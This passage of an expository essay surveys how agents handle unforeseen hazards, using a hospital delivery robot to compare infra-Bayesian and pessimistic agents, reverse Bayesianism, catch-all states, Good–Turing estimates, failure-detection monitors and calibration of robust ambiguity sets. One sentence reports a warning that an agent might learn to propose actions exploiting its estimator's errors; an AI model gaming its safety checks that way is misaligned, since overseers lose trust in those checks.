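| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided most catastrophes without needing an accurate prior, but when nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. The test gave both agents a model of the trap, so it shows what happens when an agent badly underestimates a hazard it has a model of, but doesn't test whether partial descriptions help with a hazard it has no model of.

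Infra-Bayesianism weakens the assumption that the model class contains the truth, but Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, state that the class must still contain a true partial description. The learner also knows the full list of possible outcomes in advance, so if "damaged" is missing from that list, no partial description can include it.

### Can an agent carry out the calculations?

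One fair objection is that much of this work describes agents nobody can build. Cohen and Hutter concede that their agent is tractable only for very simple classes of models, and hope that better approximations to Bayesian reasoning will help. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the weights and to search for cautious theories. They warn that the networks will make errors, and that an agent might learn to propose actions that exploit those errors.

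Dropping the prior over worlds doesn't remove the difficulty. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm may need up to (41/ε)^d candidate policies, where d measures the complexity of the class and ε shrinks as the number of steps grows. For a million trips, two features and d = 5, that is about 10³² policies. They leave open whether a faster algorithm exists.

Kosoy and Pathak have made the most concrete progress. They found an efficient learner for a special case in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating actions to average outcomes. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, and no learner can do substantially better. But they also found that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve them unless P = NP.

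This learner isn't pessimistic about which hypothesis is true. In the simpler version used to explain it, the learner starts with a narrow estimate of each action's possible results, which can make actions look better than they are. It repeats the most promising action many times, averages the results and widens its estimate if necessary. This is a sensible way to learn when each mistake does little harm, but a robot that did this in the short corridor would break parcels until it had learned enough to stop.

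### Mentors who do not see the danger

Some safety schemes rely on a supervisor who intervenes when a machine is about to do something dangerous. Cohen and Hutter point out that the supervisor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster. The mentor in their scheme only has to avoid the disaster. For example, a hospital porter who always steers the robot down the long corridor out of habit can keep it safe from the bad join without knowing the join exists.

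A porter who habitually steers the agent down the short corridor provides no such protection, because entering the corridor then has a precedent. The twin model that ruled it out drops out after the first trip. The agent of Plaut and colleagues is also unprotected, because it never observes its payoffs and copying the porter gives it zero regret however many parcels break. They reply that any high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to abandon the application if no such mentor exists.

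Cohen and Hutter's agent can correct some of its mentor's mistakes, because it learns from rewards as well as from example. If broken parcels lower the reward, models that include a bad join gain weight, and the robot can switch corridors before the porter does. But the robot can't correct habits that leave the reward unchanged, such as brushing against patients.

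## The view that some possibilities cannot be given a probability in advance

The methods described so far assign probabilities, or sets of probabilities, to a list of outcomes. Some economists and philosophers doubt that any such method can cover outcomes missing from the list. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) start from Donald Rumsfeld's remarks about known and unknown unknowns, and argue that people can't judge the probability of a possibility nobody has imagined.

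A robot that doesn't know whether 1% or 20% of parcels break is uncertain, and needs a better estimate of the breakage rate. The original delivery robot was unaware, because its list of possible outcomes didn't include "damaged", and that outcome had to be added.

In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson define an agent as aware of a possibility if it could take that possibility into account in a decision now, without gathering more evidence or thinking further. By this definition, the robot's designer was also unaware of breakages, despite presumably knowing that parcels can break.

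### Savage's small worlds

The usual case for giving everything a probability comes from *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) by the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage proved that if a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, the person acts as if maximising expected utility with definite probabilities. In his best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. If the cook also doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, Savage handles this by using four states instead of two.

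This works for any doubt the cook can name, but Savage saw that nobody can name them all. Taken to its limit, his theory would require a person to choose one plan for the rest of their life, covering every contingency, which he called "utterly ridiculous". Even a picnic or a game of chess is too complicated to plan this way. People instead choose a "small world" simple enough to think through. Savage could give no complete rules for choosing one well, and thought it might be a matter of judgement and experience.

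A small world in Savage's sense normally merges states rather than deleting them. One could describe the original robot's model this way, with "on time" covering both intact and broken parcels that arrive punctually. Merging them would have been harmless if the designer had valued "on time" as a mixture of intact and broken parcels. But the designer valued it as an intact delivery, and the share of punctual parcels that are broken differs between the corridors.

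Savage also found that a small world can pass all his consistency tests and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose half of all days are clinic days, when a punctual delivery is worth twice as much as usual. Someone whose small world leaves out this difference in value will prefer a guarantee of punctuality on clinic days to the same guarantee on other days. Savage's method then gives clinic days a probability of 2/3, because it weights each probability by what is at stake. He thought people would rarely be misled like this, but he couldn't find a practical way to test for this and considered that a reason for caution.

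In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the economist Binmore (2017) complains that later Bayesians forgot these limits. Savage expected people to consider in advance what they would believe after every possible discovery, and to revise their gut feelings until their beliefs were all consistent. Bayes' rule has little authority unless they have done this. Suppose someone thinks E more likely than F, then learns something that rules out no part of either. Under Bayes' rule, E is still more likely. But Binmore argues that if the person had never thought through what this news would mean, it would be foolish not to think again, and they might then decide that F is more likely.

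### Reverse Bayesianism

When a new possibility does turn up, the agent has to fit it in somehow. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for this, which they published in its final form in 2013. Ordinary Bayesian learning rules possibilities out and shares their probability among the rest in proportion. Their rule runs the other way: the new possibilities take some probability from the old ones, and each old one gives up the same fraction of what it had. For any two old states s and s′,

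P(s) / P(s′) before the discovery = P(s) / P(s′) after it

A state here specifies the outcome of every available action. Two corridors with two possible outcomes each give four states, and adding "damaged" as a third outcome gives nine. Suppose delays in the two corridors are independent, and the robot has just learned that parcels can break but suspects only the short corridor of breaking them. If it gives breakages there a probability of 0.20, the rule produces the following.

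| Outcome if it goes short | Outcome if it goes long | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | On time | 0.57 | 0.456 |
| On time | Late | 0.38 | 0.304 |
| Late | On time | 0.03 | 0.024 |
| Late | Late | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| Damaged | On time or late | | 0.20 |

The short corridor's forecast becomes 0.76 on time, 0.04 late and 0.20 damaged. These happen to be the true probabilities, and the robot takes the long corridor. But the 0.20 was an assumption, since the rule only preserves the old odds of on time to late. A damage probability of 0.05 would preserve them equally well, and the robot would keep using the short corridor, because it switches only when that probability reaches about 8.5%.

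Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the probability of the new events, but reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't supply its starting probabilities either. In both cases, they say, the probabilities can be recovered from a person's preferences. This is a fair defence of a theory about people, but it is less useful for a robot, because someone has to supply the robot's probability of a breakage in the first place.

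The same rule applies when an agent discovers a connection between things it already knew about. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the disease but thought it impossible for one to lead to the other. A robot is in the same position if it has "damaged" on its list but gives damage in the short corridor a probability of zero. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later developed a more general version, in which a discovery can also show that some of the old states were impossible.

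### When a discovery changes the old odds

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule fails whenever the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend points out that they may be planning your surprise party. This possibility, which you hadn't considered, makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, so the odds between two old possibilities change.

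That example adds a new alternative, which they call expansion. The problem also arises with refinement, where an agent divides its existing possibilities more finely. Suppose you are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and it occurs to you that the difficulty of the language matters too. Because you think the cinema's owner prefers simple films and you associate simple language with thrillers, a thriller now seems more likely than before.

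The robot could easily face a case like this. If it already knows that bumps slow it down and then learns that a bad join in the floor can break parcels, it should raise the probability of a late delivery as well as add a probability of damage.

A defender can split the change into two steps. The agent first adds the new possibility and keeps the old odds, then learns something that shifts them. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, reject this because nothing happens between the steps that would count as learning. Programmers may still find the two-step version convenient to code. The second step is necessary, because a robot that could only rescale its old probabilities would never connect the bad join with its delays.

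They also consider a weaker rule, under which the old probabilities stay the same only on the assumption that none of the new alternatives is true. Refinement adds no new alternatives to exclude, so the weaker rule also fails on the film example. They leave open whether it holds for expansion. They conclude that rationality puts no general constraint on how beliefs should change when awareness grows.

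### Expecting to learn of something new

An agent may know that its list is probably incomplete. Steele and Stefánsson think much more can be said about this case, and their main principle, Awareness Reflection, is surprisingly strict. If the agent expects to become more aware, and expects nothing else about itself to change, its present probability for any event A should equal the average of the probabilities it might have later:

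P(A) = Σ P(i) Pᵢ(A)

where i runs over the possible later states of belief. In their example, you give sunshine and cloud a probability of 0.4 each, and 0.2 to some kind of weather you haven't thought of. You expect that once you have thought of it, you will give sunshine either 0.6 or 0.2, with equal chances, and cloud the other figure. The averages are still 0.4, so you satisfy the principle, although you are certain to break reverse Bayesianism. If the averages differed from your present probabilities, a bookmaker who knew this could offer you bets that each looked fair and together guaranteed a loss.

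The principle has a counterpart for preferences, which seems to be the most useful part of their account for a designer. A designer who expects to prefer the long corridor after seeing a colleague's fuller list of hazards should prefer it now. Neither version applies if the agent expects its judgement or basic values to change in the meantime, and neither can be used to work out what to expect from the fuller list.

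### A state meaning "something else"

The obvious way to represent an incomplete list of possibilities is to add a catch-all, a state or outcome that stands for everything not on the list. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of a catch-all that covers every other way the world might be, because it would need some grasp of the complete set to subtract its own list from it. They accept a narrower one that covers whatever the agent suspects it has left out. They don't think an agent that suspects no omissions should be modelled with a catch-all.

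Their main example is solar radiation management, a group of proposals for cooling the planet, for instance by reflecting sunlight back into space. A policy-maker might favour it under every listed scenario and still decide against it, because the unlisted scenarios seem likely enough and bad enough. In their model this is ordinary expected utility maximisation with one extra column in the table for the unlisted scenarios. Filling in that column takes a probability and a utility, plus a likelihood if the agent wants to learn from what it observes, and some of these are harder to find than others.

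### Estimating the probability of a new kind of incident

The probability is the easiest to estimate, because past surprises are instances of the same event. Whatever each one consisted of, something new turned up. Suppose the robot keeps a log of 200 trips. Some kinds of incident appear in it many times, and six kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

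chance that the next trip brings a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of trips = 6/200 = 3%

Six of the 200 trips each had a kind of incident that occurred on no other trip. If the next trip is like these 200, the chance that it has a new kind of incident should be about 6 in 200.

The estimate assumes that the trips are interchangeable. If a join in the floor works loose after trip 200, the log can't show its effects. The simple count also assumes that each trip has at most one incident and that the rules for sorting incidents into kinds are fixed. If four of the six were faults in different lifts, and the designer counted them all as "lift fault", only two kinds would have occurred exactly once, and the estimate would drop to 1%. Even when the assumptions hold, six incidents are so few that the estimate could easily be off by a percentage point or more.

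The estimate also counts only what the robot can record. For the original robot, which couldn't record breakages, it would have been zero.

### Why the likelihood and the cost are harder

The designer has to make up a likelihood for the catch-all, as with the "none of the above" option that Gelman and Shalizi warned about, and the choice can change the results. Suppose the catch-all has a probability of 3%, the usual trip takes 100 seconds with a standard deviation of 5, and today's trip took 115. The catch-all's probability rises to about 15% if the designer spreads its predictions evenly over trips of up to 200 seconds, but falls to under 2% if the range extends to 2,000 seconds. The log contains no evidence for choosing one range over the other. The flat likelihoods of spare hidden states have the same problem until the robot has some unusual observations to fit them to.

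The severity of new kinds of incident is even harder to estimate, because the Good–Turing count doesn't measure it. The estimate would be 3% whether the six incidents were squeaking wheels or injured patients. A hazard that occurs on one trip in 10,000 has a 98% chance of being absent from a log of 200 trips, and if it is severe enough, it may account for most of the expected harm. Assuming that new kinds of incident will be about as severe, on average, as the six that occurred once could therefore underestimate the harm.

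Karni and Vierø (2014) assign a utility to consequences that nobody can yet imagine, in a theory of people who expect to make discoveries. According to Steele and Stefánsson, the later published version interprets this utility as how much the person likes being surprised. That makes sense for someone deciding whether to visit a film festival, but a liking for surprise is a poor guide to what a hospital would give up to avoid an accident.

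### Adding the catch-all to expected free energy

An active inference agent would also need to assign a preference to "something else". The two-outcome robot's scores were 0.017 nats for the short corridor and 0.311 for the long one. We can add a third outcome, "something else", with a predicted probability of 3% in the short corridor and zero in the long one, because the robot has used the long one for years. The old outcomes keep their relative odds in both the forecasts and the preferences.

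| Preference for "something else" | Short corridor | Long corridor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.053 | 0.417 | Short |
| 3% | 0.016 | 0.342 | Short |
| 0.1% | 0.090 | 0.312 | Short |
| One in a million | 0.296 | 0.311 | Short |
| One in a billion | 0.503 | 0.311 | Long |

The robot changes corridors when the preference falls below about one in 1.7 million. Setting it to 0.1%, which was low enough to keep the robot away from a corridor with 20% breakages, does not change its behaviour. At 3%, the catch-all makes the short corridor look slightly better than before. At 10%, the long corridor scores worse because it produces fewer surprises than the preferences specify. If "something else" is equally probable in both corridors, the robot takes the short one whatever the preference is.

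The effect on ambiguity depends on how the designer builds the catch-all. A hidden state that always produces the observation "something else" adds no ambiguity, while one that could produce any outcome on the list with equal probability adds 3% of the logarithm of the number of outcomes. That is 0.02 nats for two outcomes and 0.14 for a hundred, so a designer could make the short corridor look more ambiguous just by describing its outcomes in more detail. If the robot is still learning what the catch-all produces, novelty would also draw it towards the corridor with more unknowns.

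### The case for a rough price

Steele and Stefánsson reply to such worries that people assign probabilities to vague possibilities all the time. Someone deciding whether to cycle or drive to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without listing examples such as collisions and swooping magpies. A catch-all is vaguer, but they see this as a difference of degree. The policy-maker can also learn from history, for instance that the unforeseen effects of large new technologies have often been bad.

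Leaving out the catch-all has the same effect on the decision as setting its probability to zero, so it isn't neutral either. A rough estimate may also be enough to make the decision. Suppose an ordinary planner measures its losses in late deliveries. With a 3% chance of an unknown incident, the short corridor's expected loss is 0.05 plus 3% of the average loss from such an incident, and the long corridor's is 0.40. The long corridor is better if the average unknown incident is worse than about 12 late deliveries. That threshold rises to 23 if the chance is really 1.5%, and falls to 8 if it is 4.5%. A designer thinking of blocked lifts and one thinking of injured patients would both know which corridor to choose, though neither could defend an exact figure for the loss.

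This seems right as far as it goes, and it is a better use of the 3% than feeding it into a preference distribution whose effect is hard to foresee. But the comparison worked because the two corridors had different chances of a surprise according to the log. If the incidents don't appear in the log, the designer has to find the difference another way, such as by checking other hospitals' records or walking down the corridor.

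## Whether the warning comes before the harm

The robot's designer can learn of a hazard from other hospitals' records only because parcels have already broken there. A model that revises itself, or that its designer tests against data, changes only after an observation, so it protects the first parcel only if something harmless and noticeable happens before the damage. Worst-case planning and pessimism can protect the parcel before any sign appears, but only against errors that the ambiguity set or the class of models includes. Much of the disagreement between the two approaches therefore depends on how often a harmless sign comes before the damage.

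### How long a hazard can stay unseen

If a hazard strikes each trip independently with probability p, the chance that n trips pass without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A join in the floor that breaks one parcel in five has about an 11% chance of going unseen for ten trips. A hazard that strikes one trip in a thousand has about a 37% chance of going unseen for a thousand trips. If the robot faces ten separate hazards of that size, an average of nearly four will still be undiscovered after a thousand trips.

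The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate. After n safe trips, the highest rate that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, so the answer is

p ≈ 3/n

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 20 safe trips the bound is about 14%, so the record can't exclude the 8.5% breakage rate at which the robot should change corridors. Excluding that rate takes about 34 safe trips. Excluding a rate of one in a million takes three million, or about 164 years at 50 trips a day. All of this assumes that the rate stays the same.

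A robot that changes corridors after its first broken parcel breaks exactly one, however often the hazard occurs. If the hazard is rarer, the breakage only comes later. For parcels this is a good result, and much better than the 76 broken by the robot that relied too heavily on its simplified model.

### When the first event cannot be undone

Learning from the first event is much worse if that event is an injured patient, because the harm that the lesson was supposed to prevent has already happened. Plaut and colleagues point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes an agent can recover from any error. Under that assumption, an algorithm can try everything, since it can make up for a bad start.

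The assumption takes several forms. Some proofs return the agent to its starting point at regular intervals, and others require that the agent can get from any state to any other. A third form, which is harder to spot, compares the agent with the best policy available from its current state. An agent that has ruined its prospects then counts as a success, because no action is better than any other. For example, a delivery robot that has fallen down a staircase and can't get up would meet this standard perfectly by lying still.

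Guarantees about averages have a similar weakness. If an agent's total number of mistakes grows with the square root of the number of trips, it may make about 1,000 mistakes in a million trips. Its average number of mistakes per trip still approaches zero, but that only helps when the agent can recover from each mistake, such as delivering a parcel late.

Plaut and colleagues list two alternatives to assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes. The designer can give the agent enough knowledge in advance, such as a list of catastrophic actions or a policy known to be safe, or the agent can ask a mentor. Both supply information that the agent can't safely get for itself.

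A designer can also sometimes make the first event reversible. The robot could make its first 34 trips down the short corridor with test parcels, at night, when no patients are about. But these trips test the robot only under those conditions, and Plaut and colleagues expect that any sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations that its laboratory training didn't include.

### Hazards that give a sign first

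Suppose the bad join sometimes gives the robot a harmless jolt and sometimes breaks a parcel. If jolts happen at a rate of q per trip and breakages at a rate of p, the first event is a jolt with probability q/(p + q). If the robot needs k jolts before it changes corridors, it changes before anything breaks with probability (q/(p + q))ᵏ.

| Jolts per broken parcel | Robot responds to the first jolt | Needs 3 jolts | Needs 10 jolts |
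|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97% | 91% | 72% |
| 4 | 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 1 | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A robot that waits for more evidence will raise fewer false alarms, but it is more likely to break a parcel before it gives a warning. To warn in time, the robot must also record the jolts and have some reason to connect them with breakages.

Signs within a single trip have to come early enough for the robot to act on them. If the robot sees a wet patch three seconds before reaching it and needs one second to stop, it has two seconds to recognise the problem. Several recent experiments have measured how long recognition takes.

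### How soon agents notice a changed world

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, which they presented at a conference in 2025, trained agents in grid mazes, Atari games and simulated robots, then changed the world without warning. Each agent has a world model, a neural network that predicts a compact description of the next scene from the agent's history and corrects it when the image arrives. The alarm goes off when

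D(corrected ‖ predicted) > D(corrected ‖ blank) − D(corrected ‖ image only)

The left side is the agent's surprise, measured as the distance its beliefs moved. The right side is how much the image alone improves on a guess that uses neither image nor history. Nobody has to set a threshold, which is an advantage when the change can't be known in advance.

In unchanged worlds, the false alarm rate was at most 1%, while a rival method that uses several models averaged 28% on the simulated robots and 31% in the Atari games. The delays before a warning varied greatly.

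| Change | When the clock starts | Average delay, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cars on a road become invisible | When the cars vanish | 0.01 or less |
| Lava appears near the goal | When the lava comes into view | 0.11 |
| Gravity grows stronger | When the change begins | 45.8 |
| A boxer loses the use of one arm | When the agent first tries to use it | 52.6 |
| A four-legged robot's joints become much stiffer | When the change begins | 112.9 |

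The agent detected the lava and the missing cars almost as soon as the difference was visible, which would leave time to stop. With the stiff joints, its surprise scores were hardly better than guessing at telling the changed robot from the normal one.

The point from which a warning's delay is measured matters as much as the length of the delay. In another maze, a door no longer opens, and the delay is measured from when the agent tries it. A stuck door does no harm, but if the handle were electrified, even a warning with no delay would come too late. Zollicoffer and colleagues avoid using a fall in reward as the alarm because, by the time reward falls, it may be too late to recover.

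The researchers also found that the alarm can flag unfamiliar things rather than the real change. One agent had always crossed its maze from left to right, so it had never seen the back of the door. When the researchers disabled the goal, the agent often flagged the door instead. Training it from both sides raised its accuracy from 49% to 91%. An agent that has always kept to one safe route may have the same problem, since it has seen little else.

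### Seconds and false alarms in surgery

In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on four surgical tasks, two in simulation and two on a real robot with synthetic tissue. They trained its world model only on successful demonstrations and set the alarm threshold at the highest score from 19 successful runs. A new successful run under the same conditions has at most a one in 20 chance of exceeding that score. This limits the rate of false alarms but not of missed failures.

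With a camera on the robot's wrist, the monitor caught 95.6% of 320 failures and raised false alarms in two of 80 successful runs. With a fixed camera, it caught only 46%. It also caught more of the failures that the researchers induced (99%) than of those that arose naturally (88%), which suggests that it would catch somewhat fewer in practice.

The wrist-camera alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began, on average. It took 0.07 seconds when blood covered the view, 0.44 when the robot dropped a needle, and 3.44 when the needle started in an unfamiliar place. Blood on the lens can serve as a warning, because the surgeon may be able to stop the robot before it does anything wrong, but a dropped needle is already a failure. An insecure grip falls between the two, and the monitor took almost two seconds to detect one.

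Even a low false alarm rate becomes a burden when hazards are rare. If one in a thousand of the hospital robot's deliveries went wrong, a monitor with these rates would raise about 26 false alarms for every real one, and staff might well start to ignore it.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that detects failures as they occur and leaves prediction to future work. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures from a run of unfamiliar observations and persistent uncertainty about the robot's next action. Their alarm requires both signs, because a robot can often cope with an unfamiliar scene. They report that their method predicts failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods across five environments.

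Requiring both signs also delays the warning until the slower one appears, and misses any failure that doesn't show both. Huang and colleagues tested adapted versions of the two signs separately on their surgical tasks. Checking for unfamiliar observations from the wrist camera detected 42% of failures, and checking for uncertain actions detected 29%. A rule that required both could have detected at most 29% at those settings.

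### Faults in robot arms

The active inference controller that Baioumy and colleagues tested on a simulated arm recovered 60 milliseconds after a position sensor froze. This case favours learning and checking, because a frozen sensor is not itself a harm and the arm could fall back on a camera. However, the limit on false alarms applies to each check, so a 1% limit with 100 checks a second would allow an average of one false alarm every second. The actual rate should be much lower, because the inequality behind the limit is very loose.

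*Neural Associative Skill Memories for safer robotics and modelling human sensorimotor repertoires* (Mahajan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses predictive coding, a theory of the brain closely related to active inference. The network learned two pick-and-place movements and raised an alarm when its prediction errors were unusually large. It detected 82–83% of 980 simulated faults in which a joint overshot and locked, with false alarm rates set between 1% and 5%.

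In one of their examples, a joint overshot by 10 degrees and locked, and the arm's gripper hit the floor. The network flagged the fault the moment it occurred, but the fault itself caused the collision, so a faster detector would have made little difference. A controller that kept the gripper further from the floor might have helped.

### Adapting while moving

In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) let a robot retrain itself whenever its errors in predicting its observations or its rewards moved more than three standard deviations from their recent average. When they slowed the motors in one leg of a simulated robot dog, the system quickly detected the change from the drop in reward. The dog kept tripping and sometimes fell. It needed about four minutes to walk steadily again, and in one run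 it never recovered.

Domberg and Schildbach also moved a driving policy from simulation to a real model car. Prediction errors jumped immediately, but the car still drove too close to the walls and crashed, and its driving took about eight minutes to settle. Later they put socks on the rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car sometimes spun out in corners, yet its average prediction error hardly changed. The error in predicting how fast the car was turning rose sharply, but averaging it with the other errors hid the change. They acknowledge that such agents must still make a mistake several times before they learn not to repeat it.

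A system can also adapt without a warning. In *Seeing Through Uncertainty*, Piriyajitakonkij, Yadav and colleagues (2026) built a navigation system, inspired by variational free energy, that adjusts to every camera frame. It reconstructs a clean image and steers by that. Across eight kinds of simulated visual corruption, average success rose from 73% to 92%, and in rain from 23% to 89%. The extra processing takes 0.045 seconds per frame. On a real drone with disco lights shining on its camera, the version without adaptation crashed into a suitcase, while the adaptive version flew around it.

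The adaptation worked because the corruption was visible before the drone reached the suitcase. But the system raises no alarm, and a network that restores images to their expected appearance might also remove a real hazard, such as a puddle, from the image. The experiments didn't test whether it does.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these experiments counts the harm done before the agent's first correct response. Most measure steps or seconds. Domberg and Schildbach describe falls and crashes but don't count them, and AXIOM's changed games contained no new danger.

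A better experiment would have one team build the agents and another choose the hazards, keeping them secret until the test. Only some hazards would give harmless signs first. The first harmful event would end some runs but not others. The agent's sensors would be unable to detect some of the damage, just as the original robot could not detect breakages. The test would also include harmless changes, such as repainted walls, to show how often each agent gave up a good route unnecessarily.

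The agents would share sensors, preferences and training data. One would keep a fixed model, one would revise its model, one would stop when a check failed, and one would plan for the worst case within a radius chosen in advance. The experimenters could add a pessimistic agent with a mentor, as long as they also counted its questions to the mentor.

The main result would be the number of harmful events before each agent first did the right thing, such as changing corridors. An alarm that didn't change what the agent did wouldn't count, and if the agent never responded, every harmful event in the run would be counted. This last rule matters because average delays usually leave out missed failures. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a detector can have a low detection time by flagging very few runs or every run immediately.

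When a hazard gives no warning signs, an agent that learns only from damage can't respond before the first harmful event. For these hazards, the test would show whether worst-case planning does better when nobody has told the planner about the hazard, and how many safe routes the planner avoids. When a hazard does give signs, self-revising agents might or might not change course in time. If they usually did, the case for worst-case planning would be much weaker except for hazards without signs. By the rule of three, showing that an agent causes harm in fewer than 1% of runs would take about 300 harmless runs for each kind of hazard, which is easy in simulation but slow on a real robot.

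## How much caution is right, and who sets it

A robot that plans for the worst will avoid some safe corridors along with the dangerous ones, and how many it avoids depends on a number that somebody has to choose. Robust planners have a radius, self-revising models have a threshold for adding or deleting a cause, alarms have a limit on false alarms, and Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has β. A prior also affects how cautious the robot is, though less visibly. The calculation can't supply this number by itself, because the number sets how far to distrust the calculation.

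We at least know the effects of small and large KL radii. According to *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026), a robust planner with a small enough radius needs about as much data as an ordinary one. Once the radius reaches ln(1/p), where p is the smallest transition probability in the model, the planner prepares for the worst path the model allows, and a larger radius changes nothing. If p is 1%, this happens at 4.6 nats.

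Researchers often pick a value between these ends by trial and error. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) uses a radius of 0.5 for a gambling problem, a walk across a frozen lake and the pricing of financial options, because that value performed consistently in preliminary runs. It also uses 0.5 for three kinds of ambiguity set. For the delivery robot, a total variation radius of 0.5 could raise the chance of damage by 50 percentage points, while a Wasserstein radius of 0.5, with the distances used earlier, could raise it by 25.

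### Radii based on sampling error

A more principled method is to base the radius on how far the estimate might be from the truth because the data are limited. The designer makes the radius just large enough to include the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence, and shrinks it as data arrive.

*Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that when the number of measured quantities, d, is large, a Wasserstein radius around raw data shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples. With ten quantities, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as much data. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) finds a radius by simulation instead. It generates data sets from many candidate parameter values, measures how far each data set lies from the distribution that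 produced it, and bases the radius on the candidate with the largest discrepancy.

Such a simulation allows for bad luck in the sample, but it can't reveal that the model has the wrong form, because all the simulated data come from the model. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, separate the two problems. For their method, with high probability,

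distance from nominal model to truth ≤ distance from best available model to truth + sampling term

The sampling term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The other term stays the same however much data the agent collects, and it is zero only if the truth is among the available models. If the radius is at least as large as the whole right-hand side, then with the same probability the true expected loss is no higher than the worst case the agent planned for.

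### A radius that shrinks while the error stays

On wet Fridays, the robot's trips through the short corridor average 115 seconds instead of 100, but its model is still the single bell curve with an average of 103 seconds and a standard deviation of 7.8. Trips longer than 115 seconds are late. Suppose 40% of trips through the long corridor are late and the designer trusts this figure. The robot then takes the short corridor unless its worst-case chance of being late there is above 40%.

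The designer puts a Wasserstein set around the bell curve and gives it a radius, in seconds, equal to the 95% margin of error for the average trip time, which is 1.96 × 7.8/√n.

| Trips recorded | Radius, in seconds | Highest chance of being late within the set | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.2 | 42% | Long |
| 500 | 0.7 | 24% | Short |
| 5,000 | 0.2 | 16% | Short |
| 50,000 | 0.07 | 11% | Short |

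On Fridays the true chance of being late is 50%, and the true distribution of trip times is 12 seconds away from the model's. Neither figure changes as the robot collects data. After one week, the margin of error happens to be large enough to send the robot down the long corridor every day, which is right on Fridays but wrong on the other four days. After about 60 trips, the robot takes the short corridor every day, and more data only reinforce that choice.

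A larger radius is a poor remedy here. The radius would have to be 12 seconds to include the true Friday distribution, and an opponent with that much freedom could make more than 99% of trips late on any day. The robot would then never use the short corridor, even though it is almost always on time there from Monday to Thursday.

Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026) prove the general version of this result in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. If an analyst keeps refitting a model of the wrong form, the radius of any ambiguity set that reliably includes the truth has a minimum that more data can't lower.

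### Calibrating on held-out data

A designer can also measure the model's errors on data that played no part in fitting it. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a system to predict a suitable radius for each situation, using a penalty that depends on the error e and the radius ρ:

penalty = τ (e − ρ) if e is larger than ρ, and (1 − τ)(ρ − e) otherwise

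With τ = 0.9, the penalty for a radius one unit too small is nine times the penalty for a radius one unit too large. The average penalty is lowest when 90% of errors fall within the radius.

This kind of calibration would detect the wet Fridays, but a single radius for the whole week would obscure them by averaging them with the other days. About 13 seconds either side of the predicted 103 covers 90% of the robot's trips, but this range includes 98% of Monday-to-Thursday trips and only 59% of Friday trips. The designer could truthfully report 90% coverage even though the radius is too small on Fridays, the one day when it matters.

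Zhou and colleagues reshape the set according to the circumstances. Their method records where each new observation falls within the model's forecast. On Fridays, 99% of trips take longer than the forecast's median, whereas only half would if the forecast were right. The method learns this pattern and shifts every distribution in the set to correct for it. It also adjusts the distance measure that defines the set. The radius can then shrink towards zero without excluding the true distribution, at least when the outcome is a single number within a known range.

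They tested this on simulated data with four kinds of error, running each test 100 times. When only the average had shifted, refitting the old model eventually did about as well as their method. When the model had the wrong variance, the wrong kind of tail or no allowance for a rare group of high values, refitting could not fully correct the error, and their method made consistently better decisions.

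They also applied it to power cuts in Indianapolis. The original model used records from 2014 to 2016, and from January 2017 each method made a new decision every month. They tuned every method's radius on the previous 12 months, aiming for 90% coverage. Robust planning became more and more conservative over the years when the original model was left unchanged. Refitting the model helped, but the results still got worse when conditions changed. The reshaped sets gave lower and steadier losses for most of the period, including in the most severe power cuts.

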